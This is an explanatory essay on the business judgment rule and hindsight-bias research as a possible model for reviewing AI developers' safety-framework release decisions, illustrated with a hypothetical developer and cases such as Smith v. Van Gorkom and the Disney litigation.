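# The business judgment rule as a model for reviewing AI safety decisions

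## Process review, substance review and AI safety frameworks

Under the business judgment rule, a doctrine of American corporate law, courts presume that a company's directors made a business decision on an informed basis, in good faith and without a conflict of interest. Unless the person suing rebuts that presumption, the court will not second-guess the decision, however badly it turned out. The most influential version comes from Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate. The state's public guide, *The Delaware Way*, calls the rule the centrepiece of Delaware's corporate law.

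Developers of the most capable AI models have to decide, for example, whether a model that might help someone build a biological weapon is safe enough to release, which is quite different from deciding on a merger or a new factory. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published a safety framework, a document setting out how the developer will assess and reduce severe risks from its most capable models. California now fines large developers that break their own frameworks, so somebody outside the company has to judge whether a safety decision was acceptable. Under one approach, taken from corporate law, the reviewer would examine how the developer made the decision and mostly avoid judging whether the decision was good.

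### One release, reviewed three ways

A hypothetical developer, Larch, promises in its framework not to release a model that could "significantly help" a person with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, unless extra safeguards are in place. Before each release, the head of testing must write an assessment, and the chief executive must then decide. The framework sets no numerical threshold for "significantly", but the testers privately use one. They start to worry when novices with the model complete twice as many steps of a harmless stand-in task as novices with only a search engine.

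Tests put Larch's new model at 1.8 times, with a margin of error from 1.3 to 2.4. The head of testing asks for three more weeks to run a larger trial, but a competitor is about to launch. The chief executive reads a one-page summary that gives the 1.8 but omits the margin of error, and ships the model with the ordinary safeguards.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold. More testing does not always resolve the uncertainty. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, activated stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky (2026), the Anthropic employee who led the rewriting of its framework, wrote in the post *Responsible Scaling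 Policy v3* that more than nine months later, after a randomised trial, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Text review would compare Larch's conduct with its published document. Larch followed the procedure, since the head of testing wrote an assessment and the chief executive made the decision. Whether the model would "significantly help" novices is open to dispute, and Larch has the stronger argument because the document does not tie "significantly" to a figure. If the document set the limit at two, Larch would comply with a result of 1.8 but not with 2.1, and the reviewer would not have to ask whether the trial was large enough to tell those two results apart.

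In a substance review, the reviewer would ask whether releasing the model was right, or at least reasonable. The reviewer would have to judge how well the stand-in task predicts real weapons work, how many people might attempt that work, how many of them the ordinary safeguards would stop, and what the public gained by having the model three weeks sooner. These questions matter most, but a judge or a state attorney general is poorly placed to answer them. A reviewer who tries to answer them after an attack will also struggle not to be influenced by the attack, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias.

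A process reviewer would ask how the decision was made. They would want to know what the chief executive had read, why the margin of error dropped out of the summary, and whether the request for three more weeks reached the top and got an answer. They would also ask whether the chief executive's pay depended on the launch date and whether anyone wrote down reasons before the release. Larch does badly on these questions, and would do badly even if the model were harmless. Another developer could run the larger trial, hear out the objectors, leave the decision to people with nothing to gain from it, keep a full record, and still release a model it should have held back. A process reviewer would normally let that decision stand. Lawyers use the term "deference" for accepting a decision one might not have made oneself.

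### What the rule presumes, and what rebuts it

Directors owe their company duties of care and loyalty. Care requires them to inform themselves properly and give each decision the attention it needs. Loyalty requires them to put the company's interests above their own and act in good faith, by honestly trying to fulfil their duties. A director who knowingly disregards those duties acts in bad faith. *The Delaware Way* adds that loyalty bars directors from causing the company to break the law for profit and requires them to make a good-faith effort to ensure it has policies for obeying the law, which is part of their oversight duty. So if a statute requires a developer to follow its own safety framework, a board that knowingly broke the framework to meet a launch date could hardly claim the protection of the business judgment rule.

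*The Duty of Care in American Corporate Law* (Eisenberg, 2004) breaks the business judgment rule into four conditions. The directors must actually have made a judgment, so the rule does not protect plain inattention. They must also have informed themselves as far as they reasonably believed appropriate, acted in good faith, and had no financial interest in the matter. If all four conditions hold, a court reviews the content of the decision only for rationality. This standard is very easy to meet, since, as Eisenberg points out, people often call conduct unreasonable but very seldom call it irrational.

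Some courts hardly look at the content of a decision. In a 1968 Illinois case, a minority shareholder in the company that owned the Chicago Cubs sued because its president, Philip Wrigley, refused to install lights for night games while the team lost money. According to the shareholder, Wrigley simply thought baseball was a daytime sport. The court dismissed the claim, saying that whether the directors had decided correctly was "beyond our jurisdiction and ability" (quoted in Bainbridge, *The Duty of Care and the Business Judgment Rule*).

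Bainbridge also quotes a 2000 Delaware Supreme Court decision that lists the ways to rebut the presumption. A plaintiff can show that the directors had an interest in the decision or lacked independence, that they did not act in good faith, that their decision had no rational business purpose, or that they reached it by a grossly negligent process, which includes failing to consider material facts that were reasonably available. Gross negligence is carelessness well beyond an ordinary lapse. To judge it, Delaware courts consider how much time the directors had, what they read, how critically they read it and whether they sought expert advice. They would want to know if the directors had relied on a one-page summary that left out the margin of error.

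Rebutting the presumption does not by itself win the case. Velasco (2004) explains in *Structural Bias and the Need for Substantive Review* that a plaintiff who proves a breach of either duty moves the case to a much stricter test, called entire fairness. Eisenberg's example is the sale of the film company Technicolor. Its chief executive agreed to a price of $23 a share and called the board to a meeting two days later. Most of the directors knew little or nothing of the sale until they arrived, and nobody had made a prudent search for other buyers. The Delaware Supreme Court held in 1993 that the board had not reached an informed decision, and that the directors must therefore prove that the deal was fair. They later did so in the lower court. A safety regulator could likewise review the merits of a release only when the process behind it had failed.

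Courts therefore hold directors to a lower standard than the one directors should meet. Eisenberg calls the first the standard of review and the second the standard of conduct. The two are the same for motorists, who should drive carefully and are judged on whether they did. Directors should also act with reasonable care, but a Delaware court will find a breach of that duty only if their process was grossly negligent. Even then, many will owe no damages, because Delaware lets a company's charter include an exculpation clause, which protects directors from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty or bad faith. In the Walt Disney Company litigation, the Delaware courts described liability for breach of the duty of care as rare. Judges are lenient because they do not want fear of lawsuits to deter directors from taking sensible risks. *The Three Fiduciaries of Delaware Corporate Law*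 (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) disagrees with Eisenberg's account, treating the divergence between the two standards as more apparent than real.

Three current and former Delaware judges argued in 2001 that courts should drop even the rationality check, because informed, disinterested directors acting in good faith cannot reach an irrational decision. Eisenberg thinks this is plainly wrong, since a doctor can study the literature carefully and still conclude, irrationally, that a diet cures brain cancer. Good faith and real inquiry are also hard to observe directly, so an absurd decision is useful evidence that one of them was missing. Eisenberg's argument seems stronger, especially for AI, where the developer writes most of the record that a process reviewer would read.

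### What a safety framework contains

AI safety frameworks usually centre on a set of if-then commitments. A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do that would pose a severe risk. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Reaching a threshold triggers safeguards, which may be security measures against theft of the model or restrictions on what users can get it to do. The rest of a framework is decision procedure, which covers when to test, who decides and when to halt. The research organisation METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found capability thresholds in nine, conditions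 for halting deployment in nine, and some form of accountability in all twelve.

Much of the wording in AI safety frameworks is loose. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The best score was 34% and the median 18%. The scores measure what companies put in writing, and actual practice may be better or worse. But the study found that the vagueness of the commitments makes it difficult to tell whether a company has kept them. Some commitments became vaguer over time. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as a substantial acceleration of AI research, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. In the next version, it compared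 the pace with "historical rates" and dropped the doubling example.

A legal penalty for breaking its own commitments gives a developer another reason to promise little and to word its promises vaguely, since breaches of exact promises are easier to prove. If Larch publishes "twice as many steps", a result of 2.1 exposes it to a fine, which in California can reach $1 million per violation. If it publishes "significantly more steps", it can contest almost any result.

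It is hard to say how far this incentive already shapes frameworks. The xAI and Google DeepMind revisions came before California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, so its fines cannot fully explain them, and Stelling and colleagues allow that some changes may reflect learning, or a change only in what the company discloses. Anthropic's case is more directly relevant. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to serve as its legal document and kept its older, more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher argues that the result is a vague binding document alongside a detailed voluntary one. Anthropic says the voluntary policy sets out what it believes best practice should be, even where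 that goes beyond the law. Both accounts can be true, since a company that wants to promise more than the law requires has good reason to put the extra commitments in a voluntary document, where regulators cannot fine it for breaking them.

Exact thresholds put pressure on testing as well as drafting. Anthropic's earlier policy would have required a pause or slowdown if a model was found to have crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, but maintains that the company made no unreasonable calls. Williams and Freund describe the same perverse incentive in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The threat there was commercial loss, but a fine would create similar pressure, which at Larch would fall on the 1.8.

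### An analogy, and a question in two halves

The business judgment rule itself applies more narrowly. It protects directors against claims made on the company's behalf, usually in a derivative suit, which shareholders bring in the company's name. It does not stop a regulator from enforcing a safety law, or protect a company against a person its product has injured. Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that AI developers whose negligence causes physical harm or property damage may already have to pay the victims under ordinary tort law, and that courts often treat the breach of a protective statute as powerful evidence of negligence. Applying the rule to AI safety decisions is therefore an analogy, and it has an obvious weakness: shareholders profit when bold decisions succeed and can spread their losses across many companies, while the people a biological weapon would kill have neither advantage.

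Still, the analogy suggests a possible remedy for vagueness. Suppose Larch faced a penalty only for deciding carelessly, in bad faith or with a conflict of interest. It could then publish its figure of two without fearing that a result of 2.1 would bring an automatic fine. The chief executive would have to address the figure in writing. Some regulators already ask for material that such a review could use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that certain rules require developers to give, in their model reports, their reasons for going ahead with deployment. The remedy depends, though, on process review replacing or at least softening the penalty for missing the figure. If a regulator added process review but still fined every departure from the text, Larch would have as much reason as before to write "significantly".

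The other half is whether frameworks would still constrain companies if missing a threshold carried no penalty. Larch could publish an exact number and then treat it only as a topic for discussion. It could practise paper compliance, hiring people to produce assessments, minutes and statements of reasons that satisfied the reviewer but changed nothing about what it released. If its next model came out at 3.5 times, a well-documented meeting would be enough for the decision to ship it to pass review, unless that decision was irrational.

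## Smith v. Van Gorkom: judging how a board decided

*Smith v. Van Gorkom* is Delaware's best-known ruling on whether directors informed themselves before making a decision. The directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, had agreed to sell it for $55 a share, and the trial judge cleared them. In January 1985, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed by three votes to two, holding that the directors had been grossly negligent, although nobody had accused them of dishonesty or self-dealing.

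### The sale of Trans Union

Trans Union had plenty of cash but too little taxable income to use up its tax credits. Its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, who was close to retirement, considered selling to a company that could use them. His chief financial officer, Donald Romans, had roughly worked out whether a buyer could borrow the purchase price and repay it from Trans Union's cash flow. This would be very easy at $50 a share and very difficult at $60. Van Gorkom picked $55, had the company's controller check the financing, and took the figure to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially. The figure was based on what a buyer could finance, as the court pointed out in its opinion (reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care*), and nobody had worked out what the company was worth.

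Pritzker agreed within days and wanted an answer by the evening of Sunday, 21 September 1980. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon on Saturday. An hour before the meeting, he told his senior managers about the deal, and almost all of them opposed it. The board talked for about two hours and approved it. That evening, at a party he was hosting for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera, Van Gorkom signed the merger agreement, which neither he nor any other director had read.

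The majority based its finding of gross negligence on these facts:

- Most of the directors did not know what the meeting was about until it began.
- They had no papers to study. Van Gorkom gave a 20-minute talk about an agreement he had not read.
- He did not tell them that he had proposed the $55 himself, or how he had arrived at it, and they did not ask.
- Romans told them that $55 was at the beginning of the fair range. No director asked why, or asked to see his study.
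- They had no valuation of the company. They compared the offer with the share price, which several of them thought was too low.
- They did not consult the company's investment bank, adjourn for a few hours or ask Pritzker for more time.
- There was no emergency, only Pritzker's deadline.
- The minutes did not mention two conditions that the directors later said they had attached to the sale, and the defendants never produced the agreement in its original form.

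The court did not find that the price was wrong. The offer was 48% above the last closing price and 39% above the highest price in six years. The majority noted that the shareholders had not claimed that $55 was grossly inadequate. It sent the case back to the trial court to determine the company's fair value, with damages due only if that value exceeded $55.

Later events gave mixed evidence about whether the price was fair. Trans Union's bank listed more than 150 possible merger partners, but the company ended up with no better firm offer. However, the investment firm KKR offered $60 before withdrawing within hours, and a General Electric subsidiary was prepared to pay $2 to $5 more than Pritzker if he gave it more time, but he refused. A court reviewing the substance of the decision would have had to weigh this evidence, whereas the majority only had to establish what the directors knew,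 or could easily have found out, on 20 September.

The directors also relied on a meeting the following January, a month after shareholders had sued. With three outside lawyers present, they reviewed the whole history of the deal and voted unanimously to proceed. The minutes recorded a discussion "at great length". On paper this was by far their most careful meeting, but the majority gave it no weight because by then the contract with Pritzker left the board no safe way to withdraw. A reviewer could apply the same test to an AI developer by asking whether the company could still have delayed a release when it made its careful assessment.

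Justice McNeilly, dissenting, accepted the majority's account of the law but thought it had misjudged these directors. The five insiders had worked at Trans Union for a combined 116 years, and the outsiders had a combined 78 years' experience as chief executives. Within the previous three months, the board had reviewed a five-year forecast and a consultants' study that took 18 months to prepare. The majority replied that neither document valued the company and that nobody had mentioned either of them at the meeting. The majority seems right on this point, because experience might help a director judge a price, but these directors could not have learned from it how the $55 price had been set.

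### Exculpation, fairness opinions and paperwork

The parties settled before any court assessed damages. Even so, the ruling alarmed company boards, and the cost of directors' liability insurance rose sharply. Mitchell (*Proceduralism*, 2023) counts the ruling as the first of three Delaware decisions in eighteen months that weakened the business judgment rule.

Delaware's legislature responded in 1986 with section 102(b)(7), the statute that permits exculpation clauses. Shareholders must approve such a clause, and it cannot cover bad faith, knowing breaches of the law or improper personal benefits. Most large companies adopted one. Open Casebook describes *Van Gorkom* as a policy experiment whose results lawyers and lawmakers disliked, and calls it doubtful that a Delaware court would impose liability on the same facts today.

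Since 2022 Delaware has also let companies protect their officers from claims that shareholders bring directly, but not from derivative suits. If Larch, the hypothetical developer, were a Delaware company, its chief executive could still owe damages in a derivative suit for a grossly negligent release decision, while equally careless directors would owe none if the charter had the usual clause protecting them.

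The ruling also changed what boards buy and write down. A fairness opinion is a letter in which an investment bank states that the price in a deal is financially fair to shareholders. The majority said the law did not require one. Boards still had good reason to get one, because Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and suitable experts. Fairness opinions became routine in sales of public companies. The majority also wrote that directors facing this sort of accusation need "some credible contemporary evidence" that they knew what they were doing, which longer minutes and thicker board papers provide.

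Critics say the case produced only paperwork. The Trans Union board might not have learned from a bank's letter how Van Gorkom had arrived at his price, whereas Romans was in the room and could have explained for free what his figures did and did not measure. Boards may also gather information only to protect themselves, and Engert and Goldlücke (2014) warn in *Why agents need discretion* that courts may find it hard to distinguish this from real diligence.

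The reply is that boards also deliberated more. A bank has to do some valuation work before it can write its letter, and directors who receive papers several days in advance have time to notice what is missing. The Trans Union sale depended on haste and secrecy, and both are harder to manage when a board has to leave a proper record. Longer minutes do not settle the argument, because a board can produce them without thinking harder. What goes into the papers probably matters more. Trans Union's directors would have learned more from a page setting out Romans's objections than from a letter calling the price fair. Similarly, Larch's chief executive needed the margin of error more than a consultant's certificate that the release was reasonable.

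### How poor a process can pass

In 1995 the Walt Disney Company hired Michael Ovitz, a Hollywood agent, as its president. It dismissed him fourteen months later with a severance package worth about $130 million. Shareholders sued, and after a 37-day trial the directors won. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the result in 2006.

The court compared what Disney's compensation committee did with what it should have done. Ideally, each member would have received a spreadsheet showing what Ovitz would collect if the company dismissed him in any given year of his contract, an expert would have explained it, and the committee would have attached it to the minutes. Instead, the committee worked from a summary of terms. Two members may never have looked at the spreadsheets a colleague had prepared, the pay consultant did not attend, and the minutes recorded no discussion of the grounds on which Ovitz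 could leave with full severance. Engert and Goldlücke add that the committee approved the main terms in a one-hour meeting that also covered other business.

The committee's process still passed the court's review. The court agreed that the documentation left "much to be desired", but it accepted testimony that colleagues had explained the figures to the whole committee. Members knew that early dismissal would cost about $40 million in cash, plus the value of the share options, which they had the means to estimate.

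Open Casebook reasonably asks whether Disney's process was really much better than Trans Union's, and suggests that Delaware courts have retreated in how they apply the law while leaving its wording alone. One substantial difference is that two directors and a consultant had spent time valuing the package, using more than one method, before Disney's committee met. Nobody at Trans Union had done equivalent work, so even a director who asked good questions would have found no valuation. On that reading, a reviewer can forgive untidy records if the analysis existed and reached the people deciding. Larch's case falls between the two, because its testers had done the analysis but the most important part never reached the chief executive.

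The Disney court also distinguished carelessness from bad faith. It approved a definition of bad faith as "intentional dereliction of duty, a conscious disregard for one's responsibilities", and held that gross negligence alone never qualifies. If it did, the exculpation clauses that the legislature had allowed would not cover any careless decision.

### Can a decision be bad enough to prove bad faith?

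Delaware courts will tolerate even very poor decisions if directors follow a reasonable process. Under *Caremark*, a 1996 decision better known for the directors' oversight duty, directors are not liable for a decision that a judge or jury considers "stupid", "egregious" or even "irrational", as long as the process was rational or they used it in a good-faith effort to serve the company. The Delaware Court of Chancery repeated *Caremark*'s wording in 2009, when shareholders blamed Citigroup's directors for ignoring signs of trouble in the mortgage market. Saunders (2009), in *Delaware Chancery Court Reaffirms Strength of Business Judgment Rule*, notes that the court let one claim proceed, over a $68 million pay package for the departing chief executive, because there is "an outer limit" to what a board may decide to pay. So courts can still review the content of a decision to some extent.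 In another 1996 case, which Engert and Goldlücke quote, the same court had mentioned a theoretical exception for egregious decisions, but added that it had never led to an award of money.

Rosenberg (2006), in *Galactic Stupidity and the Business Judgment Rule*, argues that the exception is real and works through the good-faith requirement. If directors deliberated rationally, the court does not review the decision itself. If there is no sign that they did, the court looks at the decision, and a sufficiently terrible one shows that they acted in bad faith. Rosenberg reads the 2005 trial ruling in the Disney case as an example of this approach. Directors found to have acted in bad faith could have to pay damages themselves.

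Rosenberg takes a position between the three Delaware judges, who would drop the rationality check, and Eisenberg, who would keep it. Suppose Larch ships its model at 3.5 times, after a long meeting with expert advice and full minutes. Under Rosenberg's approach, a court would stop once it found the deliberation rational. Eisenberg would have the court also ask whether any rational person could have released the model. Rosenberg's test is less useful against paper compliance, because a company can satisfy it with a convincing record of deliberation.

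### Why courts defer, and how far the reasons go

Engert and Goldlücke list the usual reasons for deference. Business decisions depend on circumstances that judges do not know well, and judges may be prone to hindsight bias. Able people might refuse to become directors, or demand more pay, if they could be liable for honest mistakes. Investors also have other remedies, such as tying executives' pay to the share price, voting directors out, writing different terms into the charter or selling their shares.

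Another reason is that the threat of liability can deter executives from taking risks that are good for shareholders. Take a project with a 60% chance of making $500 million and a 40% chance of losing $300 million. On average it makes $180 million, so shareholders who own small stakes in many companies would want it to go ahead. A chief executive who owns 0.4% of the company gains about $720,000 on average. Now suppose that when such a project fails, courts wrongly blame a careful executive one time in ten and order the executive to repay the whole loss. The executive then faces a 4% chance of owing $300 million, and would be foolish to approve the project. These reasons all concern shareholders, and whether they also hold for outsiders whom a decision might injure is a separate question.

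The argument about risk depends on how often courts get it wrong, which Engert and Goldlücke modeled mathematically. In their model, a manager chooses between a safe project that yields nothing and a risky one that yields R if it succeeds and L, a negative number, if it fails. The manager can learn q, the probability of success, by making an effort. Shareholders want the risky project whenever q is greater than −L/(R − L). In the example above, that threshold is 300/800, or 37.5%.

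In the basic version, a court hears a case only if the risky project has failed. The court can tell perfectly whether the manager made the effort to find out q, but it observes q only with error, as q + ε. It imposes liability if this number falls below its standard. If the error is small, managers who took good bets are fairly safe and those who took bad ones will probably have to pay. As the error grows, the probability of liability approaches one half whatever the true value of q. Managers then demand more pay to cover the risk of losing lawsuits they should win.

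The best rule depends on how the manager is paid. Managers paid in salary and shares are already too cautious, so courts should penalise careless preparation but never the choice itself. If the company can also use options and bonuses, it can offset some of that caution. Courts should then impose some liability for poor judgment only if their accuracy is above a certain threshold. Engert and Goldlücke accept that specialist courts might be accurate enough. By the same logic, an AI regulator with the staff to rerun Larch's trial would have a stronger case than an ordinary court for reviewing the release decision itself.

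Two assumptions in the model matter for Larch. The first is that the manager has no private reason to prefer the risky project. A chief executive whose bonus depends on the launch date would have such a reason. Engert and Goldlücke say the analysis changes fundamentally without this assumption, and there may be more reason to penalise the choice itself. The second is that courts can judge preparation well. The main results hold if courts make a moderate amount of error, but with enough error the best rule is sometimes no liability at all. Spamann (2015), in *Monetary Liability for Breach of the Duty of Care?*, doubts that courts judge process better than substance. Directors receive far more information than they can check, and it is hard to reconstruct later which items they should have questioned. *Van Gorkom* was perhaps an easy case because the board had so little information.

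Spamann also denies that court error alone justifies having no liability. Share prices and accounting profits are unreliable measures of a manager's work too, and executives can manipulate both, yet companies base pay on them. Under the informativeness principle, a standard result in contract theory, the best incentive scheme gives some weight to any extra evidence about someone's conduct that costs nothing to obtain. Less reliable evidence should get less weight, but not zero. Spamann therefore considers partial liability, for example 1% of the loss. In the example above, the executive would then face a 4% chance of owing $3 million, an average cost of $120,000 against an average gain of $720,000, so the project would probably still go ahead.

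Most of the apparent disagreement with the Konstanz model comes from the size of the penalty. Engert and Goldlücke assume that a manager who loses in court loses everything the law can take. They concede that, with a suitable cap on damages, even a very error-prone court could usually do some good, but they doubt that courts could set the right cap, which would depend on the difficulty of the case and the manager's wealth and attitude to risk. Spamann replies that companies face similar difficulties whenever they design executive pay. California's fines for AI developers are already capped, and the company pays them, so the fear of ruining an individual is a weak argument against letting a regulator review the substance of a safety decision.

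Spamann's main argument against liability is the cost of litigation. Out-of-pocket expenses in a case like Disney's can exceed $10 million, and the time executives spend on the lawsuit may cost a large company much more. Shareholders of a listed company learn only a little from the lawsuit, because the share price is already a fairly good guide to how well managers are doing. The case for liability is stronger when other evidence is worse, as in private companies with no share price. This arguably applies to safety decisions too, since a share price is unlikely to show that a developer took a reckless risk with a model until the harm has happened.

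## Experiments on hindsight bias in judgments of fault

A court usually reviews a decision because something has gone wrong, so the judge knows an outcome that the people who made the decision did not. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how such knowledge affects judgment. He gave students a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace treaty. He told each of four groups a different outcome, so at least three groups heard something false. He then asked them how likely they would have thought each outcome if they had not been told what happened. A fifth group made estimates without being told any outcome. People rated the outcome they had been told as more likely than everyone else did.

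Rachlinski (2000), in *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts*, explains that people absorb an outcome automatically and draw further conclusions from it. Someone who hears that the British won a war may decide that weapons and training matter more in such wars than knowing the terrain. That belief survives even if the person tries to forget who won, because they do not notice that it came from the outcome. By 2000 psychologists had run nearly 130 experiments on hindsight bias, and every published test had reproduced it. Roese and Vohs (2012) list studies of it in auditing, business start-ups and public policy, among other fields.

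### A flood precaution, before and after the flood

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested for hindsight bias in judgments of negligence. They had 76 Stanford students watch slides and listen to a half-hour recording about a new drawbridge in Duluth. Ice or debris caught under the bridge in winter could flood the riverbank, and the city had to decide whether to pay an operator to watch for this and raise the bridge. One group heard the evidence as members of a planning committee, before any flood. The others heard it as jurors, after a loose barge and some ice had dammed the river and flooded a bakery.

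The same six witnesses gave practically the same evidence each time. The river had risen to dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters, while a retired one thought it had happened four or five times in 40 years. Because an operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood $1 million, everyone was instructed to favour the operator only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

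Before the flood, 6 of 25 students (24%) wanted to hire the operator. After it, 15 of 26 (58%) held the city liable for not hiring one.

The judge also warned another group of jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events could have gone differently. The city's lawyer asked them to picture an operator sitting in a booth all winter for nothing. This made almost no difference, and 14 of 25 jurors (56%) still found the city liable.

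Other researchers had already tried to reduce hindsight bias by urging people to work harder, paying them for accuracy and telling them about the bias, with little success. Asking people to write out how other outcomes could have happened has reduced it in some experiments. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that a verdict form could require jurors to do this. Hiding the outcome from whoever judges negligence would work better, but a jury can generally guess that a negligence trial follows an accident.

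The experiment was small, the jurors were students who did not deliberate, and nobody told them that the bakery had to prove its case. Oddly, among students who favoured the precaution, the average probability estimate was nearly the same before the flood (about 16%) as after it (18%). The students may have first decided who was right and then picked a number above or below 10% to match.

Kamin and Rachlinski also acknowledge that the planning committee may have been the group that erred, since people may underrate disasters that have not happened yet. This matters for AI developers because a company that wants to launch has its own reasons to keep its risk estimate low, even though an estimate made before release is free of hindsight.

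### The negligence formula

The Duluth instructions were a version of a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under the formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the loss if the harm happens (L). Under the law, P is meant to be the probability as it reasonably appeared at the time.

Suppose the three extra weeks of testing would have cost Larch $10 million and prevented an attack that causes $1 billion of harm. The testing is worth its cost if the chance of that attack is above 1%. If Larch reasonably put the chance at 0.5%, the expected loss was $5 million and Larch was not negligent under the formula. If a jury that knows about the attack puts the chance at 2%, the expected loss becomes $20 million and the same decision is negligent. The estimates differ by only 1.5 percentage points, and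 few people could say with confidence which was reasonable before the release.

If hindsight multiplies estimates by four, as in this example, it changes the verdict only when the reasonable estimate was between 0.25% and 1%. With a loss of $10 billion, the precaution would have been worth taking at any probability above 0.1%, so Larch would be negligent by its own estimate of 0.5%. NYU's *Fighting Hindsight Bias in White-Collar Investigations* reports that worse outcomes produce a stronger bias. So the estimates people make after a catastrophe deserve the least trust, but a developer cannot blame hindsight for a verdict that its own estimate supports.

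### Professionals and judges

The harm in Larch's case would come through someone else's crime. Therapists face a similar problem, because under the *Tarasoff* decision they may have to protect other people from a patient they believe is dangerous. LaBine and LaBine (1996), in *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias*, gave 297 community residents descriptions of such cases. Some read that the patient became violent, some read that the patient did not, and the rest did not learn the outcome. The residents rated how foreseeable violence had been, how reasonably the therapist had acted and whether the therapist was negligent, and their judgments showed hindsight bias.

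Professionals may be better at keeping their estimates of risk separate from their judgments of fault. In *Hindsight bias among psychiatrists*, 235 psychiatrists reviewed hypothetical cases of patients with suicidal or homicidal thoughts. Half of them were told that a death had followed the patient's release. Knowing this affected their estimates of the risk, but not their view of whether the care had met the professional standard.

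Judges also show hindsight bias. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested 167 federal magistrate judges. In one problem, a court had penalised a prisoner for filing a hopeless lawsuit, and the prisoner had appealed. The researchers told each judge one of three results (the appeal court had upheld the penalty, cancelled it or ordered a milder one) and asked which of the three had been most likely. Among judges told that the court had upheld the penalty, 81.5% said that upholding it had been most likely, compared with 27.8% of those told that the court had cancelled it. If the news had had no influence, the shares of judges choosing the result they were told would have added up to 100% across the three groups, but they added up to 172%.

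That question required a prediction, which judges seldom have to make. In 2016, Oeberst and Goeckenjan tested 84 German judges on negligence. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports that knowing the outcome biased their negligence judgments too.

The exception is probable cause, the reasonable grounds that American police need for a search. Judges sometimes rule on it before the search, when police ask for a warrant, and sometimes afterwards, when a defendant wants the evidence thrown out. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave judges a hypothetical case in which an officer outside a rock concert smelled what he took to be burnt methamphetamine in a parked car. Of the judges asked to issue a warrant, 23.9% found probable cause. Of those told that the officer had searched without a warrant and found ten pounds of the drug and a gun used in a murder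 that day, 27.7% did, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

*Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2011) reports three later experiments by the same three researchers, with 900 judges. The judges again ruled much the same way whether they ruled before a search or after learning its result. Knowing the result distorted their estimates of how likely the search had been to find something, but not their rulings. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) suggests that judges decide probable cause by consulting detailed case law rather than by estimating probabilities. In an experiment reported in *Search and Reflect* (Marshall, Brank and Groscup, 2024), however, participants found probable cause more often when they knew what a search had turned up, so deciding a question of probable cause does not by itself seem to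 protect people from the bias.

These studies used different questions and different hypothetical cases, so comparisons between them are rough. Still, the psychiatrists and the probable-cause judges had a professional standard they could apply without first estimating probabilities. A general question about reasonable care gives a judge much less guidance.

### When a bad outcome is real evidence

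Some of what looks like hindsight bias may be sound reasoning. *Finding Error* (Sanchirico, 2003) separates two questions that experiments tend to conflate. Using an outcome is irrational when you are asked what you would have predicted without it, but it can be rational when you are working out what somebody else knew, if that person was better placed to judge the risk and now cannot or will not say everything they knew. An AI developer could easily meet both conditions after an accident.

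Suppose 10% of developers are careless, and that serious harm follows 5% of careless developers' releases and 1% of careful developers' releases. Out of 1,000 releases, careless developers make 100, of which 5 cause harm, and careful developers make 900, of which 9 cause harm. Careless developers therefore account for 5 of the 14 harmful releases, or about 36%. A reviewer who knows only that harm occurred should raise the probability of carelessness from 10% to 36%. The developer was still more likely careful than not, so the reviewer should not rule against it because of the harm alone.

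People find this kind of reasoning difficult. In another problem from the 2001 study, a barrel fell from a warehouse hoist and injured a passer-by. Workers secured barrels negligently one time in 1,000. A badly secured barrel broke loose 90% of the time and a well-secured one 1% of the time. The chance that negligence caused the accident was about 8%, because well-secured barrels were far more common. About 40% of the judges correctly chose the lowest range on offer, 0 to 25%, and about as many chose the highest, above 75%.

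Sanchirico's point is a good reason to be cautious about the size of the effects in the experiments. The Duluth jurors may have suspected that the city knew more about the river than its witnesses admitted, and that suspicion could explain some of the gap between 24% and 58%. It does not explain much of the effect among the judges who predicted the appeal, since their task did not involve inferring what anyone else knew about the facts.

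### Did courts invent the business judgment rule to deal with hindsight?

Rachlinski (1998) argues in *A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight* that courts adapted to the bias long before psychologists measured it. If nobody can reliably reconstruct how likely a harm looked beforehand, it makes sense to avoid the question, and courts do this in two ways. They exclude some information that nobody could have had at the time, such as the repairs a defendant made after an accident, or they use a standard that existed before the event. For instance, a doctor who followed accepted medical practice is not liable for malpractice. Rachlinski counts the business judgment rule among these adaptations because it spares directors liability for decisions that look negligent only in hindsight.

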